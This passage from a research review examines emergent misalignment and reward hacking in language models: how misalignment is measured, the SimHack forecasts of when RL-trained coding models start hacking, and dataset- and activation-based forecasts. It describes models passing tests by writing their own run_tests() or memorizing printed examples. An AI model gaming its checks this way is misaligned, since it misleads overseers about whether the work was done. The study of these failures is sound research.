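Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the format of the data.

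| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

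Removing a misalignment direction found in a different model can make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because all three of Nadaf's fine-tuned models were trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found high similarity between models of that kind. The results disagree mainly about code, where Nadaf's evidence comes from a model before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through this model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations overlapped substantially across four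 subjects, including code (0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions). This shows that the starting model represents recklessness similarly across subjects, but not that fine-tuning on insecure code uses that representation.

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on this shared part of the activations by removing it throughout training. Across three seeds, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing a random part of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. The model also stopped giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on, so the removal may have eliminated its ability to play a reckless character. The experiment used a single 14-billion-parameter model.

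The advice-trained models came from separate runs on different data, and their similarity could hardly have reached 0.90 if the seed strongly affected the direction. So for this format, the seed seems to have little influence on the direction, though it may still affect how far a run moves along it.

### Seeds, data and measurement

Studies can report different rates of misalignment because they measure it differently, as well as because their seeds or data differ. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7.5 percent of the time on the original eight questions. Their new fine-tuning run could account for some of the difference from 20 percent, as could any change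 in how they scored the answers.

Most studies use a language model as a judge to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from collapsed runs, like those in the earlier section on failed fine-tuning, from counting as misaligned. Judges disagree considerably. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 completions, the judges' scores differed by an average of 2.27 points out of 10, more than most gaps between secure-code and insecure-code models. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels random errors, but not a judge's tendency to be strict or lenient.

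The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a 2026 study that averages its results over three seeds, varied its cutoff from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the pattern of results before versus after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks. Comparing rates within a study therefore seems safer than comparing them between studies.

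Two measures of misalignment can also give different results for the same models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. But fine-tuning raised the probability of fixed misaligned answers relative to aligned ones by almost the same amount in all three, with average shifts of 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 on a validation set. That set had only ten pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, so it may miss whatever is distinctive about the financial one.

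A single misalignment rate can also miss differences in the kind of bad behavior. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions could differ greatly in which behaviors had become more common.

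Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, with a single seed. Using the same seed for a misaligned model and its harmless counterpart probably doesn't rule out training randomness as an explanation for their difference, although they argue that it does. The two models learned from different answers, so their weights diverged from the first step. Even Chang and colleagues' reruns with identical data and seeds were only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds. Some of the differences between behavior profiles may therefore be due to chance, and repeating a few of the combinations with new seeds would show how much.

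When two studies report different rates of emergent misalignment, the easiest way to look for the cause is to have one judge score both studies' answers to the same questions. If the rates still differ, researchers can retrain with several new seeds, and then with data rewritten to match in format and length. Few studies have done all of this, so a difference between two published rates usually can't be attributed to one cause.

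All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment also occurs after reinforcement learning, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) traced it to reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Li and colleagues haven't tested their distance measure on reinforcement learning. The seed could matter more there, because one run may find a flaw in the reward early while another finds it late or never.

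## Forecasts of reward hacking and misalignment made before training

When a reward has a known flaw, researchers can measure how early different runs start to exploit it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 RL runs of language models learning to write code, then built a simulator that forecasts when a new training recipe will lead to reward hacking. The simulator replaces the network's weights with a smaller set of numbers and calculates how training changes them, as latent policy gradients did for the maze agents. It also draws random outcomes at each step, which latent policy gradients does not, so it can forecast the spread across runs as well as the typical result.

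### Two ways to pass a test without solving the problem

The models train on short programming exercises from LeetCode. An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check. In the first environment, the prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A model can write its own run_tests(), and the weaker check then uses that version. In the second environment, the weaker check covers only the examples printed in the problem, so a model can memorize them. One answer to a problem about coloring a grid returned stored results for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

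A successful hack therefore earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. A and B tie in the same way in the three-action example, but here correct solutions to hard problems are rare, and the hack can work on all of those problems.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, they record its last step. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes, which differ in the loophole, the size of the model (0.6 or 4 billion parameters), the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate, among other settings. The runs produced more than 19.3 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU hours. The starting model's hacking rate was a poor predictor of the onset, because some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

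### How the simulator works

SimHack describes a model by the probabilities that its answer to each training prompt is correct, a hack, or anything else. For the first environment, Deng and colleagues estimate these by sampling 1,024 answers per prompt from the starting model. The simulator then goes through the recipe's schedule of prompts. At each step, it uses each scheduled prompt's current probabilities to draw as many outcomes as the recipe would generate answers.

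Each outcome with reward q becomes a signal,

a = (q − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt at that step. This imitates GRPO, the RL algorithm that trained the real models, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose 16 answers to one prompt include two correct solutions, one successful hack and 13 wrong programs that compile. The mean reward is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 1.17, so the correct solutions and the hack each get a signal of 2.08. If all 16 answers earned the same reward, the signal would be zero and the prompt would teach the model nothing.

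The last part is the update. For each prompt, the simulator tracks how far training has shifted the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, both relative to the third outcome. Call such a shift Δ. It changes at each step in proportion to

A × Δ + b

where A and b depend on the signals from the whole batch. The b term adds a push, and the A term amplifies or weakens the shift that has already built up. If a prompt starts at 10 percent correct, 1 percent hacks and 89 percent other, a shift of 1 in the log-odds of hacking raises the share of hacks to 2.7 percent.

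A hack on one prompt can make hacks more likely on every other prompt. For each prompt, SimHack learns short lists of numbers that determine how strongly that prompt influences others and how strongly others influence it. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to a few reference runs, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. They also scale the updates to the recipe's learning rate and smooth them over successive steps. Because the learned numbers are specific to each prompt, SimHack can't forecast training on prompts that the reference runs never used.

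### Forecasts for a larger model

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one recipe. They then simulated 100 runs for each of eight recipes of the 4-billion-parameter model to forecast the onset, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs per recipe. The loophole and the set of prompts stayed the same.

They also compared SimHack with forecasting from real runs, which takes more compute. They randomly split each recipe's ten real runs into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The average error was 11.3 percent for SimHack and 23.5 percent for the five real runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the real runs. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast puts the recipes in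 exactly the right order.

| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs | Implied standard deviation between runs, as a share of the typical onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompt order, first version | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Random prompt order, second version | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| Prompts with most hacks first | 8% | 27% | 45% |
| Prompts with most hacks last | 18% | 45% | 74% |
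| Easy prompts first | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| 32 answers per prompt instead of 16 | 19% | 40% | 67% |
| 64 answers per prompt | 8% | 22% | 37% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | not measurable |

The zeros in the last row are probably there because neither the real runs nor the simulated ones reached the onset, so all of them were assigned the last step as their value. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

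### How much the onset varies between runs

Deng and colleagues show the spread between seeds only in plots, but it can be estimated from the error of the five real runs. Those runs use the same recipe as the runs they are used to predict, so their error is due only to chance. If onsets are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the medians of two groups of five runs differ by 0.60s on average. The last column of the table therefore estimates s by dividing each error by 0.60. These estimates are rough because there are only ten runs per recipe and onsets may not be normally distributed.

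Across the seven recipes with measurable errors, the standard deviation of onset between runs averages about 44 percent of the typical onset. Even if the median were forecast perfectly, a single run would typically differ from it by about 35 percent, or 70 steps in either direction for a recipe whose median onset is step 200. SimHack's 11.3 percent error is for forecasts of a recipe's typical behavior, and a developer who trains once should expect a much larger error. The medians of the real runs are also uncertain, so the test is too noisy to show how much of SimHack's remaining error comes from the simulator.

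These spreads don't include variation from prompt order, because Deng and colleagues treat the order as part of the recipe and use the same one for all ten runs. In McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment, by contrast, the seed determined the order of the data. A developer who lets the seed shuffle the prompts would presumably see more variation than the table shows.

A cautious developer may care most about the runs that start hacking early. Deng and colleagues therefore also scored forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset, using a loss that penalizes forecasts four times as heavily for being too late as for being too early. On this measure, SimHack was barely better than five real runs, with an average loss of 7.9 percent against 8.3. It did better on four recipes and worse on three. With 32 answers per prompt, its loss was almost four times that of the real runs.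 The simulator therefore predicts the middle of the distribution more reliably than its early end.

Chance affects the outcome largely through the first successful hacks. If each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being a hack, a step with 16 prompts and 16 answers per prompt has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one. With 64 answers per prompt, the chance rises to 64 percent. This likely explains why recipes with more answers per prompt often reached the onset of hacking earlier. Similarly, in Geodesic's simulations, the first few batches determined which of two equal strategies took over.

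The choice of recipe can move the onset much further than this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a second language model as the judge, and added a bonus for one known quirk, such as praising one's own answer. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings and never began in the other two. During the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they measured whether the quirk was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Hacking tended to begin earlier when this association was stronger (rank correlation −0.83 across the six settings). A developer could check for the association early in a run, but not before it. The settings apparently had one run each, so a difference like 68 versus 91 steps could easily be chance.

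### Choosing a prompt order with the simulator

Because simulated runs need almost no compute, Deng and colleagues used SimHack to compare prompt orders. They wrote several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained real models with them. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before it began. Simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders.

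This shows that the chosen orders work, but not how much the simulator contributed. All the handwritten orders were meant to delay hacking, and Deng and colleagues don't report training with the orders SimHack ranked lower. If those had also done well, the success would be due to the people who wrote the orders rather than to SimHack's ranking.

When training put easy prompts first, a common choice in RL, reward hacking began earlier than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard prompts are left for the end, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks.

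The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so SimHack should save compute after a few recipes. These figures leave out the initial sampling, which draws 1,024 answers from the larger model for each of 992 prompts. That is about a million answers, or about as many as 20 of the model's average training runs generate with the default settings. A developer has to do this sampling only once per starting model, and it involves no weight updates.

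### What the forecast assumes

SimHack forecasts behavior on the training prompts, so in this report's terms it is an in-distribution forecast. It gives no information about whether a model that rewrites its tests during training will also deceive users afterwards. SimHack also works only for loopholes that someone already knows about, because the reference runs are useful only if a program can label each answer as a hack or not. In a new environment, a developer would have to train new reference runs, as Deng and colleagues did for the second loophole.

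Deng and colleagues did the work at Google Research, a large developer, but they used two small models, both from the Qwen3 family. Measuring how much the onset varies for a model of the size developers deploy would require several RL runs of one recipe at that size, and results at 4 billion parameters are a weak substitute. They do show that the onset can differ across ten runs of one recipe by a large fraction of its typical value.

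### Forecasting misalignment from a dataset

A developer who plans to fine-tune on a new dataset may have no reference runs. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, test whether someone could forecast a dataset's effect on a model by reading the data. Each of their more than 5,000 questions covers one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, flattery or deliberately poor work. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will increase that failure.

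Ten of the datasets contain answers written to show one failure in one field, such as flattering business advice. Six contain ordinary questions and answers, and 16 are samples of real training data, most with some bad examples mixed in. To measure a failure mode, Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, and sample 20 answers to every question. They count a failure as emergent when the model picks the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes in the same model.

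The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets, and none of these models or datasets appear in the data used to build the forecaster. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older, weaker models and wants to make forecasts for a stronger one on new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions.

The main measure is AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC for the eye scans. Here it is the probability that the forecaster ranks a question where the failure emerged above one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

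| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own behavior | 0.45 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| How often each failure mode emerged in the past, and nothing else | 0.71 |
| Frontier models that also see results for weaker models on the same dataset | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Frontier model that gets the four signals in its prompt | 0.79 |
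| Four signals combined by a fitted formula | 0.80 |

The frontier models received 100 training examples, the definition of the failure and the rule for deciding whether it emerged. They still ranked the questions less accurately than a table of past frequencies that does not use the dataset.

### The four signals

The best forecaster combines four numbers, all available before fine-tuning. The first, α, is how often the failure mode being forecast emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs. The second, γ, is a score for how coherently the dataset pushes toward that failure. One language model inspects the dataset and writes a short report, and another uses the report to assign the score. The third, B, is the dataset's highest γ across all failure modes, which measures how strongly it pushes toward bad behavior of some kind. The fourth, b, is how often the model picks the misaligned option before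 fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues rescale each signal to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then combine them in a logistic regression:

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

The forecast is 12 percent if every signal is average, 48 percent if γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, and 2 percent if both are one below. Because B is the largest of the γ scores, the two have a correlation of 0.97, and the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure makes it less likely. Dropping γ slightly improves the results.

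Reading the data matters most when a developer is choosing between datasets. Within a single failure mode, α is the same for every dataset, so it ranks them no better than chance. The forecaster that uses only α and b reaches an average AUROC of 0.70 within a failure mode, and adding the scores from the data raises this to 0.79. Those scores add nothing when the dataset is fixed and the models vary, which leaves only b, a weak signal, to distinguish one model from another. Chen and colleagues describe the result as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results on insecure code, the starting model explained most of the variation, which suggests that such an estimate leaves out a lot.

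### One fine-tuning run per label

Chen and colleagues don't mention repeating any fine-tuning run with a new seed, and their counts are consistent with one run for each pairing of model and dataset. The 426 test labels come from 27 pairings, with 15 or 16 failure modes each. They found that resampling the models' answers would change about 2 percent of the labels, but this measures only the noise in testing one fine-tuned model, not the chance that a second fine-tuning run would have produced different behavior.

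If labels depend on the seed, even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each failure can't reach an AUROC of 1. Suppose a failure never emerges in 60 percent of questions, always emerges in 10 percent, and emerges in 40 percent of runs for the remaining 30 percent. The overall rate is then about 22 percent, the same as in the test set, and this forecaster would reach an AUROC of 0.94.

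The limit is easier to calculate with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always forecasting 22 percent scores 0.173 on this test, and the four-signal forecaster scores 0.134, about 23 percent lower. If a failure emerges in a share π of a recipe's runs, two runs have different outcomes with probability 2π(1 − π), and the lowest possible average score for that question is half that, π(1 − π).

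In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on insecure code, three of the 11 models run with two seeds showed a significant effect with only one of them. If labels disagreed that often here, the limit would be about 0.136, and the forecaster would already have reached it. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 models and the tests differ. The real limit is probably lower, because some of Chen and colleagues' datasets are harmless and should rarely produce a failure with any seed. Requiring an effect larger than harmless fine-tuning produces should also exclude some small differences between runs. The limit could be anywhere from close to 0 to about the forecaster's current score, so that score alone can't show how much the forecaster could improve.

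Chen and colleagues attribute 8 percent of the variance in the training labels to the failure mode, 33 percent to the dataset, 19 percent to the model, and the remaining 40 percent to particular pairings of model and dataset. Because each pairing had only one run, we can't tell how much of that 40 percent reflects real differences in how models respond to datasets and how much is chance variation between runs. A second short fine-tuning run for each of the 27 test pairings would give a direct estimate of the variation between runs.

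One of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the seed may matter. They used the forecaster to remove 244 of 1,000 rows from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues for training language models, and compared this with removing 244 rows at random. The table gives the average increase in misaligned answers after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | All rows | Rows removed by forecast | Rows removed at random |
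|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

When models were trained on a random three quarters of the dataset, which has nearly the same content as the whole, the result doubled for one model and almost halved for another. Training on fewer rows may explain some of this, but it would have to affect the two models in opposite ways. Variation between runs is a simpler explanation, and it would make the smaller differences in the table impossible to interpret. In longer open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering by forecast had no clear advantage over keeping all the data.

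The 426 questions are also not fully independent, since they share nine datasets and five models. Chen and colleagues calculated their error margin for the AUROC, 0.774 to 0.827, by resampling the questions as if they were independent. When they repeated the whole procedure with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The forecaster did better than chance in every repeat, but its accuracy on one new model and dataset is much less certain than the error margin implies.

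### Simulating fine-tuning by shifting activations

People can't always tell from reading a dataset how it will affect a model trained on it. Researchers have found that a model can pick up a preference, such as a love of pandas, from number lists written by another model that was told to have it, even when no list mentions pandas. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast such effects from the model's activations before training.

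They run the training examples through the model and record the activations at the last token of each one, at every layer. Averaging over the examples gives one list of numbers per layer, h. They then ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favorite animal is, and add a multiple of the average to its activations a at each layer:

a′ = a + c × h

The forecast is the share of answers that mention pandas. The number c controls how strongly the data influences the model, and no weights change.

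| Qwen3-14B: share of answers naming the target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. The average error is 40.5 points, compared with 46 for assuming that fine-tuning changes nothing. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2 percent and the observed share was 63.4 percent.

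The method also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on four other datasets. Those forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 points for assuming no change.

The New York result shows another weakness. Fine-tuning on a comparison dataset with no hidden preference also cut the share of answers naming New York, from 75.8 to 0.8 percent, so most of the drop seen with the New York data came from fine-tuning in general. The method reported no effect for the comparison dataset, because Wang and colleagues record a forecast as zero when it differs from the untrained model by less than a threshold they don't state.

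The choice of c makes the successes harder to judge. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the best result, which they describe in an appendix as the largest value at which the model still writes coherently while showing the preference most strongly. Choosing c this way will tend to produce forecasts of increases, as it did for New York. If "best" instead means closest to the observed outcome, choosing c requires the fine-tuned model, so the method isn't a forecast.

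Increasing c can't fix the underestimates. For the Reagan data, the forecast rose to about 20 percent at c = 2, then fell below 12 percent at c = 3, where the model starts to produce nonsense. Real fine-tuning can push a preference to 98 percent without breaking the model, so a single shift of the activations seems unable to reproduce the effect of thousands of small weight updates.

Shifting the activations toward one set of safety data, by adding twice the average, raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75 to 47.25 percent. Shifting them by the same amount in the opposite direction raised it to 48.00 percent. The increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the training data contain. On a second dataset, only adding the average raised the rate, so this explanation doesn't apply to every dataset.

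Wang and colleagues don't report repeating any fine-tuning run, so the observed shares may depend on the seed. A new seed is unlikely to turn 98.4 percent into 22 percent, but the gap between 25.8 and 30.0 percent for pandas could be smaller than the variation between runs. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the panda data took 42 minutes on one GPU, compared with about seven for the forecast, so a developer could do five runs in three and a half hours and measure both the average and the spread.
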